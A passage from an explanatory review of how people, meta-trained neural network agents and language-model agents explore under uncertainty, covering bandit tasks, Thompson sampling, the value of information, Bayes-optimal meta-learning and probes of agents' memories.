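*Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested the second possibility on pooled data from 1,392 people aged 10 to 74, who played almost 170,000 games. The information bonus and the noise both rose with the number of free choices, as before. The researchers then trained several kinds of neural network to predict each first free choice. Networks can learn complicated patterns, so if the extra noise came from a hidden rule, they should have closed most of the gap in prediction accuracy between long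 and short games. The table shows the networks' average accuracy on games held back from training.

| Prediction method | One free choice | Six free choices | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula, fitted to each person | 79.9% | 73.7% | 6.1 |
| Networks that don't know who is playing | 81.1% | 73.1% | 8.0 |
| Networks that know who is playing | 81.9% | 75.9% | 6.0 |
| Networks, each person's first game only | 82.8% | 75.3% | 7.5 |
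| Networks with a memory of earlier games | 78.4% | 73.0% | 5.4 |

The networks given the player's identity fitted the choices considerably better than the formula did, but choices in long games remained harder to predict. Within a long game, choices became more predictable with fewer turns left, as one would expect if people vary their choices while there is still time to benefit.

Still, "random" here means only that nothing in the recorded data predicts the choice. Luo and colleagues point out that they did not record where people looked, how much they fidgeted or whether they were bored, any of which might have determined some choices. They also describe an experiment in which Wang and colleagues gave people identical games twice. Part of the variation in choices recurred the second time, so it wasn't random, but a substantial part did not recur.

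The extra noise depends on how many choices remain. It provides little evidence about whether people track their uncertainty, because a player knows the same amount at the first free choice of a short game and a long one. To test whether noise also depends on uncertainty, a researcher has to vary what the player knows.

### Bonus and noise as separate signs of uncertainty

In *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration* (2018), the psychologist Samuel Gershman separated two ways uncertainty could affect choice. An upper-confidence-bound rule adds a bonus to each machine's estimated payout, proportional to the standard deviation of that estimate, and picks the machine with the highest total. Thompson sampling draws a random value for each machine from the player's beliefs about its payout and picks the machine with the highest draw.

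The two rules respond to different features of the player's uncertainty. A bonus matters only if the player is less sure about one machine than about the other, which is relative uncertainty. Thompson sampling depends on total uncertainty, because the draws vary more, and so contradict the estimated averages more often, when the player is unsure about either machine. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* (2020) puts both into one formula for the probability of choosing machine 1:

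$$P(1)=\Phi\left(w_1V+w_2(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)+w_3\frac{V}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

$V$ is the difference between the estimated averages, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the estimates, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If only $w_1$ is nonzero, the player ignores uncertainty and chooses with constant noise. Adding $w_2$ gives an upper-confidence-bound rule with noise. With $w_3=1$ and the other weights at zero, the formula is exactly Thompson sampling, because the difference between two normal draws has a mean of $V$ and a standard deviation equal to the square root in the formula.

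Suppose machine 1 looks better by 2 points. The table compares a Thompson sampler with a player who adds a bonus of one standard deviation to each estimate and whose choices have constant noise with a standard deviation of 4 points.

| Uncertainty about machine 1 | Uncertainty about machine 2 | Chance of choosing machine 1 with a bonus | Chance with Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 69% | 76% |
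| 6 | 6 | 69% | 59% |
| 6 | 2 | 93% | 62% |
| 2 | 6 | 31% | 62% |

The bonus has no effect when the player's uncertainty about both machines rises equally, whereas Thompson sampling doesn't depend on which machine the player knows less about. Gershman found evidence of both effects in two experiments, and a mixture of the two rules fitted people's choices best. People therefore seem to combine directed and random exploration. The two may rely on different brain processes, because Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017) found that inhibiting the right frontopolar cortex with magnetic stimulation reduced only directed exploration (*A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*).

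The separation works neatly only for two machines. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* notes that a Thompson sampler with two options is always more likely to choose the one with the higher estimate, but with three it may not be. Suppose one machine is known to pay 50 on average and two others each have an estimate of 49 with a standard deviation of 10. The sampler chooses the known machine only 29% of the time and each of the others 35% of the time. Someone who saw these choices could easily mistake the sampler for a player who adds a bonus for uncertainty.

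### Less known or less visited?

Researchers calculate the standard deviations in such formulas from what the player has seen, rather than measuring them in the player. When all machines' payouts are equally variable, a bonus for uncertainty is hard to distinguish from a bonus for rarely played machines, as it was in the simulated agents. The Horizon Task has this problem too, since its less-known machine is always the one that has been played fewer times.

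*Dissociable neural correlates* addresses this problem with two kinds of machine. A safe machine always pays the same amount, while a risky one pays amounts that vary around an average. After one turn on each, the player knows the safe machine's average exactly but the risky machine's only roughly. Swapping which machine is risky reverses the relative uncertainty, and two risky machines have more total uncertainty than two safe ones. A bonus based on the number of visits would be the same in all of these pairs.

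But equal counts introduce a different confound, because some people enjoy gambling and would choose the machine with variable payouts even after learning everything about it. Simulations in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (2019) suggest how to tell the difference. An agent designed to seek information chose between a small certain reward and a larger one that it received half the time, without knowing those odds at first. It took the risky option for about ten trials, until it was confident of the odds, and then switched to the safe one. A researcher could similarly check whether a person's preference for the risky machine fades with experience. The noise in people's choices could also come from simple miscalculation, since an average of varying payouts is harder to keep in mind.

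Models of these choices also need a separate term for novelty, because a liking for new things could otherwise inflate the estimated bonus for uncertainty. The models in *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* include a bonus for options that are new to the player and a fixed chance of choosing at random, alongside the terms for uncertainty.

### Paying for useless information

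People sometimes want information that they can't use. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bennett, Bode and colleagues, 2016), 80 people played a lottery with an even chance of winning 20 cents. While they waited for the result, they watched five cards turn over one by one. They could choose cards whose majority colour revealed whether they had won, or cards that revealed nothing. Seeing the informative cards cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the researchers deducted only from a win.

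The cards couldn't change the result, and the players knew this. The formula for the value of information therefore gives the cards a value of zero, even before subtracting their price, so a player who wanted only money should never have paid for them. In the first experiment, with 40 of the participants, people still chose the informative cards on 44% of trials and gave up about 3% of their possible winnings to see them. People chose these cards less often as the price rose, but some still paid 5 cents.

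Bennett and colleagues compared two models of these choices. In one, people valued information only for the money it could bring. In the other, they also disliked spending time in uncertainty. The second model fitted 37 of the 40 people better. The second experiment varied the speed of the cards, and people were less willing to choose informative cards that turned over slowly. This is consistent with a dislike of uncertainty, because slow cards leave people uncertain for longer.

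This finding complicates the interpretation of the Horizon Task. If people dislike each moment of uncertainty about which machine is better, they gain more by ending it early in a long game than in a short one. Their bonus would then rise with the number of free choices even if they never thought about using what they learned. An experimenter would have to vary the information's usefulness separately from the game's length, for example by letting a computer make the last five choices at random, or by showing both machines' payouts after every turn. In the first case the player can't use the information, and in the second the player gets it without exploring. Someone who explores to choose better later should show no bonus in either case, while someone who just wants to know which machine is better should still show one when the computer makes the later choices.

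In *Dynamic Representation of the Subjective Value of Information*, Kobayashi, Lee and colleagues (2021) varied how useful information was by changing the rewards. People bet on whether a jar held 60% face beads and 40% house beads or the reverse, and a correct bet on one of these mixes paid more than a correct bet on the other. They first saw 20 or 30 beads and one more, and could then draw extra beads at a small cost.

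Someone who only wanted to know which jar the beads came from would draw most when they had drawn equal numbers of each kind of bead, since both jars are then equally likely. But the bet is easy at that point, because the better-paying jar is the obvious choice. In Kobayashi and colleagues' game, the bet was hardest when the evidence favoured the worse-paying jar by five beads. That jar was then about 88% likely, and one more bead could determine which bet was better. People tended to draw more when the evidence favoured the worse-paying jar, which suggests that they wanted information partly for the bet. However, they could also have kept drawing because they hoped later beads would favour the better-paying jar, so this bias alone doesn't establish their motive.

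### Belief-based agents against rules of thumb

*Human Belief State-Based Exploration and Exploitation in an Information-Selective Symmetric Reversal Bandit* (Horvath, Colcombe and colleagues, 2021) tested more directly whether people choose as an agent with a belief state would. On each of 160 trials, 24 people chose between a square and a triangle. One shape won a point 85% of the time and otherwise lost one, while the other had the opposite odds. The better shape changed every 17 to 23 trials without warning. Each shape appeared on the left or the right of the screen, and players saw the result only if they chose the shape on one particular side, though they won or lost the point either way.

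Players therefore sometimes had to choose between the shape they thought was better and the one that would show them a result. They chose the better shape 87% of the time when it was on the informative side and 66% of the time when it was on the other side.

Horvath and colleagues fitted five simulated agents to the choices. Two used no beliefs: one chose at random, and the other kept the same shape after a visible win and switched after a visible loss. The other three used Bayes's theorem to update the probability that the square was the better shape. One of them maximised the expected reward, another maximised the expected change in its beliefs, and a hybrid maximised a weighted average of the two:

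$$v=\lambda\,v_{\text{reward}}+(1-\lambda)\,v_{\text{information}}$$

The average fitted value of $\lambda$ was 0.27. Suppose a hybrid agent with this weight must choose between a square on the uninformative side and a triangle on the informative side. If it assigns probability 0.6 to the square being the better shape, it values the square at 0.04 and the triangle at 0.12, so it chooses the triangle. If the probability is 0.95, the values are 0.18 and −0.14, so it chooses the square. In both cases it thinks the square is probably better, but its choice depends on how sure it is.

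The hybrid best fitted the choices of 18 of the 24 participants. Horvath and colleagues also tested their fitting procedure by generating artificial choices from each agent and checking whether the procedure identified the agent that had made them. The procedure failed when the choices were very noisy, or when the hybrid weighted reward so heavily that it behaved like the reward-only agent, but the values fitted to the participants fell in the range where it worked. Simulated hybrids with those values also chose the better shape at almost the same rates as the participants did, 85% and 66%.

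The comparison is still not a fair test of whether people represent beliefs as probabilities, because neither rule of thumb accounts for which side shows the result. Both lose the comparison if people prefer the informative side for any reason. A better alternative model would learn a value for each shape by trial and error and add a fixed preference for the informative side.

Horvath and colleagues found that the preference for the informative side weakened slightly as people worked out which shape was better. This seems to support a role for uncertainty, but the rival agent would show the same pattern, even though its liking for the informative side is constant and it has no measure of its uncertainty. If that liking is just strong enough to reproduce the average rates of 87% and 66%, the side makes a difference of 29 percentage points when the agent would otherwise choose the better shape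 62% of the time. Once the agent has learned enough to choose that shape 88% of the time, the difference falls to 14 points, because the side changes fewer choices when the agent already strongly prefers one shape.

As Horvath and colleagues acknowledge, a better fit shows that one formula describes the choices more closely than the others it was compared with. This can rule out a rival that predicts the wrong choices, but it can't show that people calculate the quantities in the winning formula, because a different process may produce nearly the same choices. Even the hybrid model's success doesn't show that people wanted information for later use, since the agent in that model values a change in its beliefs for its own sake and doesn't plan ahead.

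More flexible models won't remove this difficulty. Luo and colleagues' networks predicted people's choices better than the formula with an information bonus, without a built-in measure of uncertainty. They may have learned to compute one from the payouts, or found some other pattern that predicts choices equally well. Luo and colleagues did not examine what the networks had learned to represent.

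## Trained recurrent agents compared with an ideal Bayesian learner

Researchers have to infer what a human player believes, but they can record every number in an artificial network's memory. They can also choose games for which they know an ideal player's beliefs and choices, then compare the network's memory with those beliefs and its choices with the ideal player's.

### Learning within an episode

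A network normally learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Meta-training uses this slow process to produce an agent that can also learn quickly while its weights stay fixed. With two slot machines, it works roughly like this:

1. The researcher draws a new pair of machines at random and doesn't tell the network how often they pay.
2. The network plays a set number of rounds, called an episode. Each choice and payout becomes part of its next input and changes its memory.
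3. A training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly, so that whatever earned more reward becomes more likely.
4. The memory returns to its starting state, and the next pair of machines appears.

The weights can't store which machine is better, because that changes from one episode to the next. To do well, the network has to work it out during the episode and keep the evidence in its memory. If $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $s_t$ the memory, $y_t$ the output and $w$ the weights, a recurrent network computes

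$$s_t=g_w(x_t,s_{t-1}),\qquad y_t=f_w(x_t,s_{t-1})$$

After training, the weights $w$ stay fixed and all further learning happens in the recurrent state $s_t$. RL² is the standard version of such an agent, trained on reward alone. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that RL² stores what it has learned about the task only implicitly, whereas designs such as VariBAD explicitly represent their uncertainty about the task.

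### Why full training should give Bayesian behaviour

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, argue that a network fully optimised by this kind of training must behave like an ideal Bayesian learner. The argument is easiest to follow for prediction. Suppose each episode uses a coin with a new bias. Before every toss, the network gives a probability $q$ for heads. Its penalty is $-\log q$ if the coin lands heads and $-\log(1-q)$ if it lands tails.

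Now take all the training episodes that began with heads, heads, tails. The network has received the same inputs in each of them, so it has to give the same $q$. If a fraction $m$ of these episodes continue with heads, the average penalty is

$$-m\log q-(1-m)\log(1-q)$$

which is smallest when $q=m$. If the biases of the training coins are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $m$ is 3/5, which is also the probability that Bayes's theorem gives. Nobody has to build a prior or the theorem into the network. The mix of training coins acts as the prior, and the network approaches the Bayesian answer by reducing its average penalty.

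The same reasoning applies to choices. Training rewards the network for its average return across tasks, which a Bayes-adaptive agent maximises if its prior matches the mix of tasks. The best policy may therefore give up early reward to learn about the task. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing driver who brakes a few times to find out how slippery the track is, even though this slows the first lap.

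The argument holds only if some setting of the weights produces the optimal policy and training finds it. The memory must also be large enough to distinguish all the histories that call for different responses, and it must start every episode in the same state. Even then, the network is optimal only for the mix of tasks it trained on. If the training coins mostly favoured heads, it will predict heads for a new coin too.

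Such a network must store more than its latest prediction, because another head should raise the prediction from 0.50 to 0.60 after one head and one tail, but only to 0.54 after five of each.

Adding a clock would be enough, though. If $p$ is the prediction after $n$ tosses and $x$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the ideal update is

$$p_{\text{new}}=p+\frac{x-p}{n+3}$$

The size of the correction to the prediction after each toss follows a fixed schedule, so the network only needs to remember its last prediction and how many tosses it has seen. In a slot-machine game, counting rounds isn't enough, because how much the agent knows about each machine depends on which machines it has chosen to play. Games with choices are therefore a better test of whether a network tracks its uncertainty.

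### Fourteen tasks with known solutions

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) ran the first detailed test of this theory in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They trained networks on ten prediction tasks and four games with two slot machines, all with episodes of 20 steps. In the prediction tasks, the network forecast coin tosses, draws from three categories, or numbers from an exponential or a normal distribution. In two of the games each pull won or lost, and in the other two the payouts varied around an average. They trained each kind of network ten times from different random starting weights.

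In the prediction tasks, the researchers compared the network's predicted probabilities directly with the ideal ones. For the slot machines, they compared expected rewards instead, because several policies can be equally good. If neither machine has been tried, for example, it doesn't matter which one the agent plays first. Their ideal player always chose the machine with the higher Gittins index.

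On both measures, the trained networks were virtually indistinguishable from the ideal agents. The ten copies behaved differently early in training but converged on the same near-optimal behaviour. Networks that had no recurrent memory and saw only a short window of recent steps did much worse. With a window as long as the episode, they nearly matched the recurrent network on some tasks but levelled off below it on others.

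Comparing rewards is a limited test because it detects only mistakes that reduce reward. In the earlier example of two machines with the same average, an agent with two pulls left loses only about 0.04 coins by starting with the machine it knows well. A network could ignore its uncertainty in many such situations without a visible drop in its average reward. Testing the network on matched histories would have shown whether it did.

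### Translating one memory into another

Mikulik and colleagues also wanted to know whether the networks worked like the ideal agents internally. They borrowed the idea of simulation from theoretical computer science. One machine simulates another if each state of the second can be consistently translated into a state of the first, so that both give the same outputs and move to corresponding states after every input. If each machine simulates the other, they perform the same computation.

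In the win-or-lose game, the ideal agent's memory consists of four numbers, the wins and losses for each of the two machines, while the network's memory has 512 numbers. The researchers fed both agents the same sequence of choices and payouts and recorded both memories at every step. Then they reduced the network's memory to the few dimensions along which it varied most, and trained a second network to translate between this reduced memory and the ideal agent's. They tested the translation on 500 episodes not used in training.

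The comparison uses two measures, each taken in both directions between the trained agent and the Bayesian learner. State dissimilarity is the distance between a translated memory and the real memory at the same moment. Output dissimilarity is how much the behaviour changes when the other agent acts on the translated memory.

In the slot-machine games, state dissimilarity was low for trained networks, but it was often no higher for untrained ones. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large network with random weights tends to put each history in a different memory state. A good enough translator can then recover the tally from that state, even though the network never learned to count and its choices are unrelated to the tally.

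Output dissimilarity was more informative. When the researchers translated a trained network's memory into a tally and let the ideal agent act on it, the ideal agent did about as well as the network. The match was less close when they translated the ideal agent's memory into the network's. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more than they need. The ideal agent has the same memory after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a network may store the two sequences differently, and then no single translation can be right for both. In 20 tosses there are more than a million possible sequences but only 21 possible numbers of heads, and training does not penalise a network for storing the order as well.

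The direction of the translation also affects what the test can show about cause. Translating from the network to the ideal agent involves reading out the tally with a probe and comparing behaviour, without changing the network. It can therefore succeed even if the network's choices depend on some other record that happens to agree with the tally. Translating from the ideal agent to the network comes closer to a causal test, because the researchers construct a memory from the tally alone, put it into the network and see how the network behaves. The results were weaker in this direction.

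But the mismatch doesn't show that the networks ignored the tally. To build the artificial memory, Mikulik and colleagues set every dimension that the tally didn't determine to its average value. A network may never have such a memory in normal play, and may respond to it oddly for that reason.

### Uncertainty that a probe can read

The untrained networks are a reason for caution about probes, which may find uncertainty in almost any large network that remembers its inputs. An untrained network of the same size is therefore an essential control. If a probe works just as well on it, training can't explain the probe's success.

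A network trained to predict can also have uncertainty that no choice depends on, as in the randomly moving agents of Guo and colleagues. The probe's estimate of the agent's position began to narrow before the wall of the room came into view, because the agent's moves had ruled out some possible starting positions. The networks also remembered an object better if it had more effect on what the agent would see later, so a memory trained for prediction may not favour what a decision requires.

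*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) repeated the simulation test with harder tasks, including the tiger problem. It compared RL² with a network of the same size whose memory learned only to predict the next observation and reward. This network's policy learned from reward and had to act on a narrow layer of 4 to 16 numbers that summarised the memory. RL² also had a narrow layer, but all of its parts learned from reward.

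On most tasks both networks came close to the optimal reward, but their memories differed. The researchers could translate ideal beliefs into the predictive network's narrow layer much more accurately than into RL²'s, and concluded that RL² failed to learn the ideal belief state. RL²'s memory wasn't a compact copy of that state, but RL² may still have tracked its uncertainty. Extra details in memory, such as the order of events, are enough to make a translation from ideal beliefs to memory inaccurate. Two agents can use their uncertainty equally well while storing it in quite different forms, so we can't determine the format from behaviour alone.

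The networks' results differed on a version of the tiger problem in which the tiger has a 10% chance of changing sides at each step. In the original problem, an agent only needs to remember how many more growls it has heard from one side than the other, but here recent growls count for more. If growls are correct 80% of the time, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.56 after left-left-right and 0.84 after right-left-left, although both sequences have one more growl from the left than from the right. When growls were correct only 70% of the time, the predictive network still came close to the optimal reward, but RL² didn't.

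Kuo and colleagues then tested these networks, without further training, on growls that were correct 80% of the time. The predictive network scored −15.9, which was nearly optimal, and RL² scored −25.6. This resembles the test of changing how reliable the evidence is, which a fixed rule should fail. But RL² had already done worse before the change. And with the task's discount factor of 0.95, an agent that did nothing but listen for 30 steps would score −15.7. The predictive network may have scored well because it learned not to open doors, in which case its score is little evidence of how it weighs growls.

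### Exploring without looking ahead

Later work has tested agents built on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer rereads a window of its recent history instead of carrying a memory vector from step to step. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) asked when such an agent would explore if its training rewarded only good results, with no bonus for trying new things. They adapted a language model with three billion parameters to play two games, one with three slot machines and one in which it crossed a grid with hidden dangers to reach a goal.

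In both games, the agent faced the same task for several episodes before getting a new one. The researchers then removed one condition at a time. The table shows the average reward, scaled so that random play scores 0 and a player who already knows the answer scores 1.

| Condition | Slot machines | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Each task lasts 30 episodes on average, with a long memory | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| A new task after every episode | 0.04 | −0.05 |
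| The shortest memory tested | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| No credit for rewards in later episodes | about the same as in the first row | 0.41 |

The agent stopped doing well when the task never recurred or when the agent couldn't remember enough. The theory predicts this, because information that will soon be out of date or forgotten isn't worth gathering. Rentschler and Roberts had also expected exploration to disappear when training gave no credit for later episodes. But it persisted in the slot-machine game, where the agent's choices still varied a lot at first and became more regular as evidence came in.

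Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to "pseudo-Thompson sampling". When the agent has little evidence about the machines, small details of its history push its estimates up or down almost at random, so its choices vary as if it were drawing values from a belief. As it gets more evidence, its estimates and choices settle. If this explanation is right, the agent explores more when it is less certain, but not in order to learn.

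An even simpler explanation is that the agent always picks the machine with the highest estimate, like the earlier agent with optimistic starting values. If each machine's chance of paying is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a machine that loses on its first pull has an expected chance of 1/3, while an untried one still has 1/2, so the agent switches. Its choices will also become more regular over time, because the estimates start out equal and then diverge. A better test would keep the difference between the estimates the same and change only the amount of evidence behind them.

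Another problem is that Rentschler and Roberts mostly use reward to measure exploration. An agent can earn more because it gathers better information or because it makes better use of information it comes across anyway. In the grid, at least, they also recorded where the agent went. It wandered widely early on and later kept to the paths that led to the goal.

### Agents that never learn to ask

Training on reward can also fail to produce information-seeking. *Learning Belief Representations for Partially Observable Deep RL*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, gives an example with a sphinx and three boxes, one of which contains a reward of 1. The agent may open only one box. It can first give up 0.2 in reward to ask the sphinx, which reveals the right box for a single step. The best plan is to ask, remember the answer and open that box, which earns 0.8 in total, compared with an average of 0.33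 for opening a box at random.

Many agents get stuck with the random box, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that an agent which has asked goes on to open the right box with probability $u$. Asking is better than guessing only if

$$u-0.2>\tfrac13$$

so the agent has to choose correctly more than 53% of the time. At the start of training it hasn't learned to remember the answer or to act on it, so $u$ is about 1/3 and asking earns only 0.13. Reward therefore teaches the agent to stop asking before it has learned what the answer is for. And once it has stopped asking, it gets no more practice with answers.

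If the penalty for asking were 0.05, the agent would need to be right only 38% of the time for asking to be worthwhile. This fits Wang and colleagues' results when they varied the penalty. Most training methods produced agents that asked when the penalty was small, but when it was large, only the researchers' own method made any progress. During training, that method gives the network the true hidden state and trains it to predict a distribution over what it can't observe. The policy then acts on samples from that distribution, so the finished agent no longer needs access to the hidden state.

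*Learning Belief Representations for Imitation Learning in POMDPs* (2019) makes the more general argument that the reward signal is generally too weak for a network to learn a sufficient statistic from it. Adding a prediction task doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) warns that a network that learns to predict only what matters for its task may discard the uncertainty it needs for gathering information.

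An agent that never asks the sphinx may still correctly assign a probability of one third to each box, but not have learned that asking is worthwhile. A researcher can test this by revealing the right box without the agent having to ask. If the agent then opens that box, it can use the information and has only failed to learn to request it. If it ignores the hint, the problem lies in its memory or in how it uses the answer.

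An agent can also learn to seek information without learning to use it. Kuo and colleagues tested this with a game in which the agent gets six pulls on eleven slot machines. One of the first ten machines pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays between 0.1 and 1, and the amount reveals which machine pays 5, so a payout of 0.3 means it is the third. Before discounting, pulling the eleventh machine first and then the machine it identifies earns 25.55 on average, while trying the first ten one by one and staying with the one that pays 5 earns 14.4.

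The predictive network learned the best plan. RL² learned to pull the eleventh machine at the start but didn't consistently use the information from its payout. This may have been partly because it had to distinguish a payout of 0.3 from one of 0.4 and connect each with a different machine. An observer who saw only the first pull would have mistaken RL² for a competent information-seeker.

That first pull is poor evidence that the agent tracks its uncertainty, even when the agent uses the answer. Every episode begins with the same uncertainty, so always starting with the eleventh machine is the best rule whether or not the agent tracks it. To distinguish the two kinds of agent, an experimenter could reveal the right machine before the first pull in some episodes, in a form the network has learned to read. An agent that tracks its uncertainty should skip the eleventh machine in those episodes.

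### Agents trained to respond to ambiguity

An agent that meets the conditions of Ortega and colleagues' argument cares about uncertainty only insofar as it affects expected reward. On the last pull, it is indifferent between a machine known to pay half the time and an unfamiliar one whose expected chance of paying is one half. People often prefer known odds, which economists call risk, to unknown odds, or ambiguity.

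Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, set out to train agents that respond to this difference. They illustrate it with boxes of ten marbles. Every marble in the left-hand box pays 0. If half the marbles in the right-hand box pay +1 and half pay −1, an agent that cares only about the average has no preference. Now suppose that the right-hand box contains only blue marbles, and the agent doesn't know what blue pays. An agent that gives −1, 0 and +1 equal probability still has no preference. An ambiguity-averse agent instead keeps a set $\Delta$ of different priors $p$ over possible models of the world $\theta$, and judges each action $a$ by the least favourable:

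$$Q(a)=\min_{p\in\Delta}\sum_{\theta}p(\theta)\sum_{o}p_\theta(o\mid a)\,r(o)$$

Here $o$ is what the agent might observe and $r(o)$ is the payoff. If one prior in the set assigns blue a payoff of −1, the agent values the right-hand box at −1 and takes the left-hand one. As the agent learns the payoff for blue marbles, the priors converge and its caution disappears.

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained an ensemble instead of building this formula into their agents. An ensemble is a group of learners whose predictions tend to agree in familiar situations and differ in new ones. The main agent sees the members' advice and learns from experience how to act when they disagree. The researchers report that their agents became sensitive to ambiguity.

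This is weaker evidence about the agent's own memory, because the agent receives the ensemble's disagreement as an input and only has to react to it, just as the agent with the cups could react to the cups still standing upright. If the ensemble counts as part of the agent, then the agent as a whole has an internal signal of its uncertainty, and its choices depend on that signal.

An agent may also avoid an unfamiliar option because it expects a low reward. A thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, which Grau-Moya and colleagues discuss, distinguishes this from avoiding uncertainty itself. Suppose one box holds equal numbers of red and green marbles, another holds an unknown mixture, and drawing red wins. An agent that avoids the second box may believe it contains mostly green marbles. If so, it should choose that box when green wins instead. An agent that avoids it both times can't be following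 a single best guess about the mixture. It is responding to how little it knows by avoiding the less-known option, whereas directed exploration would seek that option out.

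## Language-model agents that gather evidence or answer too early

A language model usually receives a game as a written description, without having practised it. Its memory is mostly the text of the conversation so far, which it rereads before every action. It has also learned from a lot of writing by people who ask questions and check their work, so it may act carefully because such behaviour is common in text.

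### Slot machines in words

Researchers have tested language models on slot-machine games for several years. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) used one called the Horizon Task, in which the best sign of information-seeking is choosing the less-known machine more often when more choices remain. *S1CogBench* (2026) reports that people chose it 10 percentage points more often in that case. Eight models, given the same game histories, all predicted a smaller increase. Because the models were predicting choices in someone else's game rather than playing, this result may understate how much they would explore for themselves.

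Letting a model write out its thinking may also affect how it explores. *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* fitted choice models to behaviour in standard slot-machine games and found that thinking moved language models towards the human mixture of random and directed exploration. But thinking doesn't guarantee good exploration. *Failing to Explore* (2026) gave models a fixed number of queries to find good solutions to a problem, and recent models, including reasoning models, consistently did worse than simple heuristics that take a few lines of code.

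Language models also respond to the names of the machines, which most slot-machine algorithms don't receive as input. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice between options that paid 75, 50 or 25 on average. In one condition, the options had random names such as "f4tjo5". In another, they were called "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", and these names were either accurate or had "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped.

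The table shows the results when each option's reward was fixed. A score of 0 means that the model always chose the best option, 1 means that it always chose the worst, and choosing at random would average 0.5. UCB1 is a standard algorithm that adds a bonus for rarely tried options and ignores the options' names.

| Agent | Random names | Accurate names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
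| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With random names, two of the models did about as well as UCB1. With swapped names, Qwen and OLMo did much worse than random choice, although trying each option once would have shown them which was best. When OLMo recommended clothes instead, still with swapped names, it chose the worst option essentially every time, for a score of 1.00.

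This failure doesn't show that the models had no measure of uncertainty. An agent that trusts the name "Highest" has little reason to try anything else, and it can't tell from a payout of 25 that another option pays 75. It may be tracking its uncertainty under a false assumption, like the agent convinced that the host never uses cup 4. Informative names can also make exploration more efficient. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2026) found that language models help explore large sets of meaningfully named options by suggesting good candidates.

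Austin and colleagues also found that models explored much more when payouts were negative, even though the differences between the options stayed the same. They suggest that the models judge payouts against a scale learned from text. A greedy agent that expects about zero from anything untried would do the same. It would leave an option that pays −50 and stay with one that pays +25, so we couldn't infer its uncertainty from either choice.

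### Finding evidence and using it

An agent's score on a slot-machine task combines how well it gathers information with how well it uses that information. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. Their game has four buttons, each of which shows red or green when pressed. One shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The agent presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, without earning anything, and then names the button it thinks is biased. On each round, up to three buttons may be unavailable.

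Each red multiplies the odds that a button is the biased one, relative to an untried button, by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each green multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A button that has shown two reds and one green therefore has a relative weight of $1.8^2\times0.2=0.65$ and is less likely to be the biased one than an untried button. With three reds and one green, its weight is 1.17 and it is more likely. An agent that preferred buttons with a high share of red would get the first case wrong.

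Guiomar and colleagues measured the quality of sampling by giving each agent's evidence to an ideal reader, which always names the most probable button. Suppose an ideal player would win 68% of games, the ideal reader would win 60% using the agent's evidence, and the agent wins 45%. The agent then loses 8 percentage points through poor sampling and 15 through poor inference.

The ideal player won 67.8% of games, people won about 61%, and the best language models did about as well as people. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the inference loss by 10.9 points on average but the sampling loss by only 3.0. Several models with extended reasoning matched or beat people at inference, but every model sampled worse than people. Writing less while sampling doesn't fully explain the models' weaker sampling, since one model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote more during the sampling rounds than for its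 final decision.

GPT-5 without extended reasoning used the evidence when giving its final answer but largely ignored it when choosing which button to press. It pressed buttons almost independently of the evidence, so the button it chose had about a 25% chance of being the biased one. After 15 rounds, its final answer had a 52% chance of being right, given the evidence it had seen. With extended reasoning, these figures rose to 61% for button presses and 80% for the final answer.

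Sampling well in this game is still limited evidence that an agent tracks its uncertainty. The best policy is always to press the available button most likely to be biased, so the agent needs to know how the buttons rank but not how sure it is. To keep the ranking right, it does have to remember how strongly the evidence favours each button. But the number of rounds is fixed, so the agent never has to decide whether it knows enough.

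### How much evidence stands behind an estimate

A language model can have the right estimate but hold it less firmly than the evidence warrants. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Answer, Different Future* with a version of the matched-history comparison. They gave nine models the results of earlier coin tosses, either as a full list or as a summary of the counts, then added new tosses and measured how far each model's estimate moved.

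They call the number of new tosses that an old belief is worth its weight. If $a$ is how strongly the final estimate follows the old proportion of heads, $S$ how strongly it follows the new proportion, and $m$ the number of new tosses, the weight is

$$w=m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

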